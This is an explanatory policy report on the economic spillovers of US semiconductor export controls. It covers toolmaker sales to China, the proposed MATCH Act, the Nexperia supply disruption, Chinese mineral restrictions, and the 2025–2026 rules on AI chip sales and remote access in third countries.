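The figures come from Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026) and Zhang's *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (2026). They are not fully comparable, because total sales include servicing and equipment sales do not. For 2025, CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* gives 27%, while Zhang gives 29.1%. Even so, the rise to 2024 and the later fall are much too large to result from different definitions.

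China's share of a company's sales can fall even when its sales to China hold steady. If a company's sales to China stay at $8 billion while its worldwide sales double from $20 billion to $40 billion, China's share drops from 40% to 20%. Demand for AI chips has raised orders from other countries since 2022, so the fall in China's share of ASML's sales probably overstates the fall in its sales to China.

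Hindustan Times reports that Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials both earn a larger share of their revenue in China than ASML, which earns 19% there. Tokyo Electron's business in China had already grown faster than its business elsewhere in the years that CSIS examined.

The evidence on Samsung and SK Hynix is weaker. The estimates by Bonnet and colleagues show no clear change in South Korea's chip exports to China, but they cover the country as a whole and stop a year before the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory. The simulation that found a gain for South Korean memory makers also leaves out that restriction. None of these studies measures what the two companies have lost since December 2024. The problems at their factories in China are a separate issue.

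### Early purchases and lasting demand

Early purchases can bring a toolmaker's sales forward without adding to the total. Suppose a company would have sold 100 machines a year to China from 2024 to 2026, but fear of a ban changes its sales to 160, 90 and 50. The total is 300 either way. A researcher with data only through 2024 would find a 60% gain, even though there was no gain over the full three years.

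CSIS considers early purchasing the most likely reason that revenue from China grew so fast at all six leading toolmakers between 2022 and 2024. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM, another toolmaker, said Chinese customers would probably buy less because they were still struggling to absorb the equipment they had. CSIS concluded that many tools were probably still waiting for installation. A Lam Research executive described Chinese customers building up inventory.

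Bonnet and colleagues also think that fear of further Western restrictions sped up Chinese orders. The largest increase in equipment exports followed the November 2023 measures, after the Dutch and Japanese governments had begun introducing their own controls.

Some of the demand was lasting, however, because Chinese factories need machines, parts and repairs whether or not Washington adopts new controls. Hindustan Times reports an estimate that these factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, uses such machines to make AI processors for Huawei. China also makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometer chips, an older type widely used in cars and consumer electronics.

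CSIS argues more broadly that toolmakers' lost sales to China should not be counted as lost overall. Chipmakers buy tools to meet demand for chips, so if China cannot buy an advanced machine, a factory in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States will eventually buy one to make the same chips. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, told investors in July 2024 that the company's forecasts depend on worldwide demand for wafers and include no separate figure for China.

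The argument that toolmakers can replace lost Chinese sales with sales elsewhere is strong for the most advanced tools, because demand for advanced chips is high worldwide. It is weaker for older tools. CSIS itself notes that companies outside China hesitate to build factories for older chips because they fear Chinese overcapacity, so toolmakers may not soon find other customers for the DUV machines that China can't buy. Spare parts and repairs for machines already in China have no other market.

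### What the MATCH Act would change

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act mainly targets servicing and older machines. Members of both parties introduced it in April 2026 (H.R. 8170 in the House). Its Senate sponsors argue that American restrictions on chipmaking equipment are stricter than those of close allies (Senate Democrats, *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*).

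American toolmakers may not service equipment in restricted Chinese factories. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ASML and Tokyo Electron can still service equipment there, even machines they could no longer sell today.

A March 27, 2026 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would first require American officials to start talks immediately with countries that make the equipment. The officials would ask those governments to adopt countrywide controls or other rules with the same practical effect. They would also ask them to require licenses for exports to certain Chinese factories and for servicing there, and to deny the applications. The officials would have to brief Congress on the talks within 90 days of the bill becoming law.

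The Senate version gives the talks 150 days, which the government could extend by up to 90. If diplomacy failed and further delay would materially undermine US national security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict the foreign equipment itself by expanding the foreign direct product rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The bill would also name five Chinese chip companies as restricted, so BIS could not remove them on its own.

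Dutch and Japanese ministers would therefore negotiate knowing that the restrictions might be imposed even if they refused. If they agreed, their governments would at least keep control of the licensing decisions. But the timetable may be too short. CSIS argues that neither country can simply agree to join a small group that controls DUV machines, because both would need demanding legislative work first. However, both governments restricted some equipment in 2023 under existing powers.

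IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), citing the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*, reports that ASML could lose $1 billion to $1.5 billion in service revenue and up to $9 billion in sales in China. ASML would probably lose nearly all of that service revenue outright, because it could not repair those machines for anyone else. The $9 billion is an upper limit, because some of those sales would have disappeared anyway as early purchases ended, and customers elsewhere might replace others. Tokyo Electron depends more on China, so it could lose a larger share of its revenue, but the available estimates cover only ASML.

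Dassen argued in October 2026 that the restrictions would also speed up China's development of competing machines. The toolmakers are more immediately concerned about their research budgets, which sales to China help fund.

Some of this loss would be intended. According to Zhang, the bill is meant to keep Chinese companies from getting around American controls through foreign suppliers and to ensure fair competition among equipment makers.

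The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on April 22, 2026, and TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* (2026) notes that it was still in the legislative process on July 22. On November 12, the Republican chairmen of three House committees called for Congress to pass it as part of the annual defense bill, which almost always passes. A spokeswoman for Senator Pete Ricketts, a lead sponsor, said on November 25 that she expected it to be included. The same day, Dutch foreign minister Tom Berendsen said during a visit to Beijing that his government was working to stop it. In early December, Congress had still not decided whether to include it.

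### Why the studies seem to disagree

Crosignani and colleagues found that American suppliers lost revenue after export controls, while CSIS found that American toolmakers' Chinese revenue kept growing. Crosignani and colleagues compared suppliers in many industries with similar companies that had no listed customers, so a supplier whose revenue grew could still count as harmed if its peers grew faster. CSIS instead compared three toolmakers' sales in China with their sales elsewhere, during a period of exceptional Chinese demand.

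American equipment exports to China did not fall even though the law had banned many of them. Chinese factories could still buy older American tools, and they were stocking up. Customs data are totals for broad categories, so extra orders for permitted machines can hide lost sales of banned ones.

European and Japanese toolmakers gained sales, while exporters in Taiwan lost them, as did Japanese makers of high-end chips after the Huawei listing. The reach of US law may explain the difference. US chip rules covered many foreign products that relied on American technology, and for those products, blocked sales exceeded sales diverted from American suppliers. Until December 2024, US rules did not restrict most European and Japanese equipment, so Chinese buyers could move orders from American to European and Japanese suppliers unless the exporter's own government restricted the sale. The MATCH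 Act would put much of the equipment still outside the US rules under the same restrictions as American machines.

The studies don't yet show how much of the allied gain came from Chinese buyers purchasing earlier than they otherwise would have. The customs data that Bonnet and colleagues used end in August 2024, close to the peak of China's share of ASML's equipment sales. An estimate that ran to the end of 2026 would include the later years of slower sales and would probably be smaller. If the MATCH Act becomes law, researchers will also have to separate the effect of the new ban from the effect of the end of stockpiling, because both would reduce sales at about the same time.

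## Supply interruptions from stockpiling, ownership rules and retaliation

Chinese chip factories that bought machines early increased their toolmakers' sales, but when a product is scarce, early buying by one customer leaves less for others. Export controls can also interrupt supplies less directly. A rule that covers a company because of who owns it can set off a struggle over that company, and a government that objects to a control can withhold its own goods. The carmakers and parts makers that then run short have usually done nothing the control was meant to stop.

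### Huawei, SMIC and the car-chip shortage

The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. In May and August 2020, BIS cut Huawei off from chips that foreign foundries made with American technology, but it let the foundries deliver chips already in production until mid-September. Huawei therefore had reason to stockpile chips before the deadline. In September 2020, BIS told suppliers by letter that some sales to SMIC needed a license, and it added SMIC to the Entity List that December. These restrictions gave SMIC's customers reason to look for space at other foundries.

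In a hypothetical example, a foundry makes 1,000 wafers a month and has no spare capacity. One customer learns that a ban on its purchases will begin in four months and doubles its monthly order from 200 wafers to 400. If the foundry accepts, the other customers' combined supply falls 25%, from 800 wafers a month to 600, although the ban does not apply to them. Once the ban starts, they can buy all 1,000 and make up the lost wafers within four months.

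Huawei's own purchases do not fully explain the car-chip shortage, which became acute in early 2021, months after Huawei's deadline. By then the ban had freed the production lines that Huawei used. Foundries could still have stayed full if rival phone makers ordered more chips in the hope of winning Huawei's customers, and if companies leaving SMIC competed for the older production lines that also make many car chips.

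Other events would probably have caused a shortage even without export controls. Carmakers cut their chip orders in spring 2020, when the pandemic closed dealerships, while people working at home bought more computers. When car sales recovered, the foundries had already given that capacity to other customers. In early 2021, a winter storm stopped chip plants in Texas, and a fire damaged a factory of Renesas, a Japanese maker of car chips.

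S&P Global Mobility's *Is the automotive industry facing another chip crisis?* concludes that stockpiling amplified the 2021 shortage. The buyers accumulating parts they did not immediately need were carmakers and their suppliers, who were reacting to a shortage, not Huawei preparing for a ban. The estimates by Crosignani and colleagues and by Bonnet and colleagues do not separate the causes of the shortage. The US measures probably contributed, but the pandemic explains the timing better.

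### The affiliates rule and Nexperia

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes diodes, transistors and other simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. The Chinese company Wingtech Technology bought it between 2018 and 2020. Nexperia makes wafers in Hamburg and Manchester, but before the dispute about 70% of its shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, that packages and tests the chips, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Many chips for European cars therefore traveled to China and back.

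BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, citing a risk that goods would reach China's military industry (Morgan Lewis, *Dutch and German Regulators Scrutinize Nexperia Transactions Amid US Export Pressures*, 2025). The listing did not cover Nexperia, because a separate subsidiary did not inherit its parent's restrictions. The affiliates rule of September 2025 extended those restrictions to companies owned 50% or more by listed entities. It adds listed owners' stakes together, so a company owned 30% by one and 20% by another is covered (The National Law Review, *BIS's 50% Rule*). The rule therefore covered Nexperia, which Wingtech wholly owned.

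BIS published the rule on September 30, 2025, the same day the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, which the government had last used in 1952. The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) explains that the order let the minister block or reverse company decisions that could harm Nexperia's future as a Dutch and European business, but normal production could continue.

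Nexperia's other directors separately petitioned the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which hears disputes about how companies are run. In October the court suspended the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, and placed the voting rights of nearly all Nexperia's shares under independent management. The same month, China barred exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants.

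The shortage affected companies that did not buy directly from Nexperia. Volkswagen, for example, warned of possible stoppages because some of its parts suppliers used Nexperia chips, according to an AFP report in Space Daily. The table draws on Chiang and Hsiao's *Nexperia chip disruptions continue to weigh on global automakers* and Transport Topics' *Honda's Profit Slips as Trump's Tariffs Take Toll*.

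| Company and plant | Effect in October and November 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Bosch, Salzgitter (Germany) | 300 to 400 of 1,300 employees on government-supported leave | Chiang and Hsiao |
| Bosch, Ansbach (Germany) | About 650 of 2,500 employees on similar leave | Chiang and Hsiao |
| Bosch, Braga (Portugal) | About 2,500 of 3,300 employees on changed hours or unpaid leave | Chiang and Hsiao |
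| Honda, Celaya (Mexico) | No vehicle production from October 28 | Transport Topics |
| Honda, other North American plants | Adjusted output from October 27 | Transport Topics |
| Nissan, Kyushu (Japan) | 900 fewer cars in one week, with a cut of 1,400 planned for the next | Chiang and Hsiao |

Across the three Bosch plants, the shortage affected about half of the 7,100 employees. Honda put the cost of its halts and cuts abroad at 150 billion yen, or about $1 billion, according to Adnkronos' *Honda Lowers Full-Year Profit Forecast* (2025). This is the best available figure for one company's loss, although Honda estimated it during the shortage. Honda's *Fiscal Third Quarter Ended December 31, 2025 Financial Results* (2026) gives a similar figure of 162 billion yen, but that is a net forecast for several effects on sales, including higher customer incentives.

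Some early forecasts of the damage are less useful. At the height of the alarm, Deutsche Bank predicted that German output would fall by 10%, and by 30% in the worst case. CDG News' *Honda trims profit outlook as tariffs and Nexperia fallout disrupt production* (2025) reports that a Honda memo to dealers put the number of affected North American vehicles at about 110,000. Honda's North American car sales for April to December 2025 were 60,000 lower than a year earlier. The two numbers are compatible because dealers can sell from stock, but "affected" vehicles may also include cars that Honda built later.

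### Which links in the Nexperia case are disputed

The US rule restricted what others could send to Nexperia but did not bar the company from sending chips from China to car plants. Its transition period had also not ended when the shortage began. The rule could therefore have caused the shortage only through the reactions of other governments and of Nexperia itself.

The Dutch government disputes the link between the US rule and its own order. It cited serious governance failures, and its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* (2025) adds that Zhang had improperly moved assets, money, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity. The dates suggest that the US rule mattered too. Van Gerven (2025), in *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia*, writes that the ministry acted one day after it became clear that the US restrictions would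 cover the company.

The two explanations are compatible. In June 2025 US officials reportedly told the Dutch government that Nexperia would remain subject to US controls unless it replaced Zhang and separated itself further from Wingtech. Van Gerven reports that Zhang resisted such measures. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* found indications that he changed the company's strategy without internal consultation "under the threat of upcoming sanctions". The US measures therefore probably escalated an existing conflict. But as early as 2023 Nexperia's managers had asked the ministry to help it gain recognition as a Dutch company, so the Dutch government might eventually have intervened even without the new rule.

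There is less doubt that the Dutch intervention led to China's export ban. *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*, a Reuters report in The Standard, describes the ban as retaliation. The two governments disagree about who is to blame. China's commerce ministry told the Dutch to correct their "mistake", while the Dutch government maintains that its order did not interfere with production. The effects of the minister's order are also hard to separate from those of the court's suspension of Zhang. The court states that the order played no role in its decision, so Zhang might have lost control, and China might have objected, even if the minister had done nothing.

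The Chinese ban caused only part of the interruption. China lifted it for civilian shipments on November 9, 2025, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on November 19, but Nexperia had split in two. Its European factories no longer supplied wafers to Dongguan, and its Dutch headquarters could no longer use the Chinese packaging plants. The court attributes the severe disruption of Nexperia's production chain to a rift that opened after the court's own measures of October 2025.

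By November 2026 the shortage had eased, but Nexperia and its Chinese arm were still split. The Chinese arm had found Chinese partners to make wafers and expected to have a complete supply chain in China for its three main product lines by the end of the year. Nexperia sued Wingtech and Zhang, alleging, among other things, that this separate supply chain was unfair competition. Wingtech had already sued Nexperia in China for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion). Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) reports that Wingtech's revenue fell by 93% in the first nine months of 2026. That fall is not a spillover, because Wingtech was the target of the US listing.

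### Chinese controls on minerals

China has also responded to chip controls by restricting raw materials, as commentators had expected. After Japan announced its equipment controls in March 2023, East Asia Forum reported that China was considering controls on products including rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets.

China first restricted two other metals, gallium and germanium, which are used in some chips, fiber optics and infrared lenses. In July 2023 it announced that exporters would need licenses from August 1. The announcement came days after the Dutch government published its equipment rule and weeks before Japan's took effect. China cited national security and did not call the measure retaliation, but the timing makes retaliation likely.

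China's license requirement applied to every destination, so European and Japanese buyers also had to wait for Chinese approval. Prices outside China rose well above prices inside it, so even buyers who still received gallium could be worse off. In December 2024, one day after the United States announced new controls on memory and chipmaking tools, China banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States. The ban also gave traders in other countries a reason to check where their customers would send the metals.

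China's restrictions on rare earths caused clearer production losses. In April 2025 China began requiring licenses to export seven rare earths and magnets that contain them. That spring, Suzuki temporarily stopped making its Swift car in Japan, and several European parts makers shut production lines. China imposed the requirement in response to President Trump's tariffs, so most of the harm resulted from the tariff dispute rather than the chip controls.

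China's October 2025 expansion of its rare-earth controls is easier to connect to U.S. export controls. A CNN report carried by ABC 17 News describes the expansion, which followed the affiliates rule, as a response to Washington's wider restrictions. China suspended the new measures before most of them took effect, so they did far less damage to production than the April licenses. Honda named rare earths as an emerging supply risk in February 2026 but reported no loss from them.

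### The truce and the rule's return in January 2027

The United States suspended the affiliates rule in exchange for China suspending its rare-earth restrictions, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The deal also helped end the block on Nexperia, although the Dutch government was not a party to it. The government said it "has been informed by China and the U.S." about the deal.

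The suspension began on November 10, 2025, and was to last a year. In September 2026 the two countries extended their truce to January 10, 2027, and BIS extended the suspension to match, as Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026) explains. BIS did not change or repeal the rule. Its requirements return when the suspension ends unless BIS acts again, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026).

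Nexperia may then come under the restrictions again, as it did in 2025, even though Wingtech no longer runs it. The rule depends on ownership, not control, and the Dutch court transferred the shares only temporarily. On this reading, they still belong to a holding company through which Wingtech owns Nexperia.

The court-appointed managers proposed that outside investors take majority control of the businesses outside China, with Wingtech keeping a minority stake. Wingtech's share would then be below 50%, and the ownership rule would no longer cover those businesses if no other listed company bought in. Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* reports that Wingtech rejected the plan as in effect an expropriation.

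### Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC factories in China

The October 2022 U.S. rules would have stopped deliveries of many of the American machines that allied companies use in their factories in China. Samsung makes memory chips in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes them in Wuxi and Dalian, and TSMC makes older processors and other chips in Nanjing. BIS gave the companies permission for one year and later replaced it with open-ended authorizations, so that their suppliers could ship approved equipment without applying for a license each time.

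In August 2025 the Commerce Department announced it would end the authorizations for the South Korean companies, which it called a "Biden-era loophole", and it withdrew TSMC's soon afterward. It replaced them with annual licenses. These limit how much equipment suppliers may ship, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions*. The department said it intended to license equipment to keep the factories running, but not to expand their capacity or upgrade their technology. It issued SK Hynix's 2026 license for Dalian in December 2025, according to The Standard's *SK Hynix conditions new US factory on more US chip equipment exports*. TSMC also received an annual license for Nanjing.

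A factory needs machines and parts for many years, but its owner now knows only what it may receive until December. One possible response is to buy early. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reports that both South Korean companies are spending more on equipment for their Chinese plants through 2027, although their access to Western tools is becoming less predictable. The plants make NAND flash, the memory that stores data in phones and data centers when the power is off. Demand for NAND is also high, so early buying may explain only part of the increase.

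Samsung and SK Hynix have probably also lost market share because of the uncertainty. Reuters reports in The Straits Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix upgrading China plants to make more advanced chips* that regulatory difficulties limited the companies' ability to refit their factories and contributed to their losses to Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a Chinese rival on the Entity List. Between 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, YMTC's share of China's NAND market rose from 28% to 38.5%, while Samsung's fell from 36% to 33.5% and SK Hynix's from 20% to 17%.

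The two South Korean companies together lost 5.5 percentage points, about half of what YMTC gained, so YMTC must also have taken sales from other suppliers. Samsung and SK Hynix would probably have lost some customers to YMTC even without the license limits. The losses that the limits did cause are a particularly awkward spillover, because they benefit a company that the United States is trying to hold back.

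SK Hynix's Dalian site shows how hard it is to measure the cost of export controls. The company built an extra production hall there in 2023 but left most of it empty because memory prices had collapsed, so export controls did not cause the original delay. NAND prices have since risen sevenfold, and SK Hynix now wants to fill the hall with equipment. It argues that this would not expand capacity because the hall already exists. The Commerce Department had not approved the equipment by November 2026, and a senior official maintained that the United States did not want more American tools used to expand or upgrade factories in China.

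The unfilled hall affects customers elsewhere, who are buying memory in a tight market, and the American government's plans. SK Hynix's US subsidiary, Solidigm, plans to spend about $45 billion on two NAND plants in New York, and people familiar with the talks told Reuters that approval for Dalian was central to that plan. The company has an obvious interest in presenting its case this way, and Solidigm's public position is that it has not decided where to build. In November 2026 the two sides were also still negotiating the 2027 license for the equipment that keeps the existing Dalian factory running.

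## Limits on buying and renting AI chips in third countries

The United States has twice tried to control who may use AI chips in countries it does not treat as adversaries. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 rationed chips by country, and BIS abandoned it before any buyer had to comply. The remote-access rule of November 2026 restricts data centers worldwide that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers, and it adds license requirements for chip sales to five countries. The second rule burdens far fewer countries than the first would have, but in those five it exempts American-owned buyers and not their local, European or Japanese competitors. In early December 2026 the rule had been in force for about two weeks, so the figures for its economic effects are forecasts.

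### Three tiers and a national quota

The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a license to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions that depended mainly on the destination. Buyers in 18 allied and partner countries could have imported chips freely. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists them: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten EU members (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden). BIS would have applied a presumption of denial to license applications for China, Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes.

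All other countries fell into the middle tier, including the remaining 17 EU members, such as Poland, Austria, Portugal and Greece. The tier also included close US partners such as Israel, India and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025).

Each middle-tier country had a default quota of 790 million TPP, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). At about 15,800 TPP per chip, that is roughly 50,000 H100s. A government that gave Washington satisfactory security commitments could have received up to twice as much. BIS would have presumed approval of applications until a country reached its quota.

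Under an exception for small buyers, each could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license. Large data center operators could ask BIS to approve them in advance. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could obtain a single authorization to build data centers almost anywhere if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries. Companies from middle-tier countries could obtain authorization only for particular countries and up to a fixed scale.

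Hughes Hubbard & Reed calculated that even that lesser authorization could give one company more than six times its whole country's default quota, and that companies without it would have to compete with other importers for the national quota. If an American and a Polish cloud company had both wanted to build in Warsaw, the American company could have relied on its worldwide authorization, while the Polish company would have needed approval for Poland or a share of the Polish quota.

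The European Commission objected as soon as the US government announced the rule. Two commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. In May 2025, amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster.

Companies did not have to comply until May 15, 2025, and BIS dropped the rule shortly before that date, so the quotas never blocked a purchase. They may still have influenced some purchases and investments. A buyer in Poland had reason to order before others used up the quota, and an investor had reason to choose Berlin over Warsaw. Any such effect would be hard to find in trade data because it could have lasted only four months, when demand for AI chips was growing almost everywhere and Chinese demand was moving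 to Southeast Asia.

### Chinese demand in Southeast Asian data centers

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as BIS tightened controls on chip sales to China. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the chips, but it appeared that they could rent time on them in another country.

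A Chinese company that rents chips in, say, Malaysia uses them over a network, and the chips stay where they are. Smuggling, which officials call diversion, means shipping the chips on to China. The November 2026 rule deals with renting through its data center control and with diversion mainly through its license requirements for the five countries.

There is fairly good evidence of large-scale renting. Industry representatives estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, although not all of that capacity runs AI chips. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, told Hindustan Times that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia servers in Thailand, a claim he attributed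 to the White House.

The public evidence of diversion consists largely of allegations about one company, Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud business with data centers across Southeast Asia. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and says some of the chips may have gone to China. Chen, in *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern*, cites reports that at least $7.5 billion worth went there. US and Singaporean authorities are still investigating. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in November that he had seen no documents showing that data center tenants had re-exported chips, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions*.

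Singapore's large share of Nvidia's revenue is poor evidence for either practice. Fedasiuk infers a good deal of Chinese activity from the nearly 20% of Nvidia's 2025 revenue that came from Singapore, but that share reflects where customers are billed, and global companies often centralize billing there. CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties* reports that Singapore's government put physical deliveries at less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue in February 2025, and that Nvidia said most shipments behind its Singapore revenue went elsewhere. The low delivery figure does not rule out diversion, because chips billed in Singapore can travel to a third country and then to China.

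The public case for including Brazil is thin. Fedasiuk called it the outlier and said he did not follow its market closely. He suggested that US officials might worry about its looser rules on disclosing who operates a business.

### When a data center needs a license

The data center control applies in every country. A supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

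Suppose an operator in Spain owns 5,000 H100s and rents 700 of them to a Chinese company's European subsidiary. Those 700 chips total about 11.1 million TPP, so the operator can keep buying chips without a license. If the subsidiary rents 800, their total is about 12.6 million. The license requirement applies to chips going to the data center, so the operator's next order would need a license even if the new chips were for Spanish customers.

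Dividing the work between sites does not lower the TPP total if the sites operate as one. Holland & Knight explains that BIS counts "linked data centers" together, meaning separate facilities that a physical or digital network joins into a single pool. If the operator rents the subsidiary 400 H100s in Madrid and 400 in Lisbon as one service, the total is again 12.6 million TPP.

The control also applies to computing power provided to a customer with no Chinese owner if that customer trains large AI models for a Chinese company or supplies such models to one. Operators must therefore know about their customers' customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators' existing contracts may not entitle them to that information.

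If a data center cannot or will not say whom it serves, the supplier must resolve that warning sign before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Holland & Knight reads the rule as presuming in such cases that the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

Chips can come under the control after they are installed. If the Spanish operator bought all its chips for local customers and starts renting 800 of them to a Chinese company in 2028, the operator itself must ask BIS for permission. Suppliers have to tell buyers about this requirement when they sell the chips.

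Operators that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, 2026, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide case by case. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that the rule does not explain what BIS will consider, or what happens to an operator whose application is still pending when the 90 days end.

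The one exception is computing power that customers use only for systems that rank or recommend products and content, such as those of online shops and social media platforms. Generative AI models do not qualify, according to *EUA impõem restrições à exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026), a report in the Brazilian newspaper Correio Braziliense.

BIS also claims that some older rental arrangements were already illegal. Its October 2023 rules required a license for chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. Holland & Knight reports that BIS now interprets this phrase to include a data center where such an entity is the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than 50% of the computing power. BIS tells companies that understood the phrase more narrowly to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions contestable, and BIS's authority over remote access is also disputed.

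An operator in Malaysia that rented most of its chips to one Chinese customer in 2024 could therefore face an inquiry over business it had thought lawful. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services. A partner that met this limit would pass the 50% test but could still far exceed 12 million TPP.

### How many chips the threshold allows

Dividing 12,000,000 by the H100's TPP of about 15,840 gives about 758 chips. The Vanguard USA cites a similar estimate from the technology news site TechCrunch of about 750 H100s or H200s. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same computing performance.

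Operators reach the threshold with fewer of the newer chips. Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100, performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Its TPP is 4,500 × 8 = 36,000, so about 333 chips (12,000,000 ÷ 36,000) reach the threshold. Nvidia sells Blackwell chips in cabinets of 72, so five cabinets exceed it. Because the rule sets the threshold in TPP, operators will be able to rent fewer chips to Chinese customers with each faster generation, unless BIS raises the threshold.

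The threshold is low by industry standards. With their servers and cooling, 760 H100s use roughly one megawatt, while Malaysia's data centers have a capacity of about 1,400 megawatts. One medium-sized Chinese customer could put an operator over the limit.

### Licenses for sales to five countries

Before November 2026, suppliers needed a license to send advanced AI chips to any buyer in about 40 countries. A new rule then added Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It also removed the exception for small buyers in the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let a Malaysian hospital import 1,700 H100s a year without a license. The hospital's supplier now needs a license to send it even one server with controlled chips.

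BIS reviews these applications case by case. Correio Braziliense reports that BIS will consider how well the country's own export controls work and how much its authorities cooperate, so a Brazilian company's application may depend partly on the Brazilian government's conduct. BIS can also add countries to the list. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) lists import restrictions and a lower standing in the US export control system among the possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion.

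Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need a license, as long as the seller sends BIS a detailed report every month. Amazon's subsidiary in São Paulo can receive servers as soon as they are available, while a Brazilian cloud company that orders the same servers must wait for a U.S. license decision. The Brazilian software association ABES warned of unequal competition, according to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026). The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* describes a "two-tier operating environment" in which American cloud companies are exempt.

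The exemption depends on American ownership, so a French or Japanese company that builds a data center in São Paulo is at the same disadvantage as a Brazilian one. Johari expects that buyers could pass US checks more easily if their ultimate customers are American companies, which would give local operators a reason to prefer American tenants.

The exemption has a plausible security reason, since the US government can more easily inspect and punish companies based in the United States. Exempt companies are still subject to the data center control, so an American cloud company in Singapore needs permission to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers. Their advantage over local companies will be small if BIS issues licenses within weeks and large if it takes many months.

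The rule also puts buyers in friendly countries in much the same position as some Chinese buyers. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed sales of H200-class chips to China case by case. One condition is that China may receive no more than half as many of a given product as customers in the United States, according to the Federal Register (2026). Malaysian companies that want the same chips now face case-by-case review too, though without that limit.

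### The UAE and Israeli chip designers

The UAE was in the middle tier in 2025, alongside Malaysia and Singapore, but the November 2026 rule treats it more favorably. Most chip sales to the UAE need a license, which BIS presumes it will approve. No license is needed if the buyer and all the end users are on BIS's list of approved companies. This treatment follows a change to BIS's country groups in July 2026. The data center control also applies in the UAE, so an Emirati operator needs permission to serve large Chinese customers.

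| Destination | AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Japan | No license | No license because of the destination |
| Poland, India | National quota or an exception | No license because of the destination |
| Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Brazil | National quota or an exception | License, case by case; buyers with US headquarters exempt |
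| UAE | National quota or an exception | License, with a presumption of approval; listed companies exempt |

For Poland and India, only the data center control has changed anything in practice, because nobody enforced the AI Diffusion Rule.

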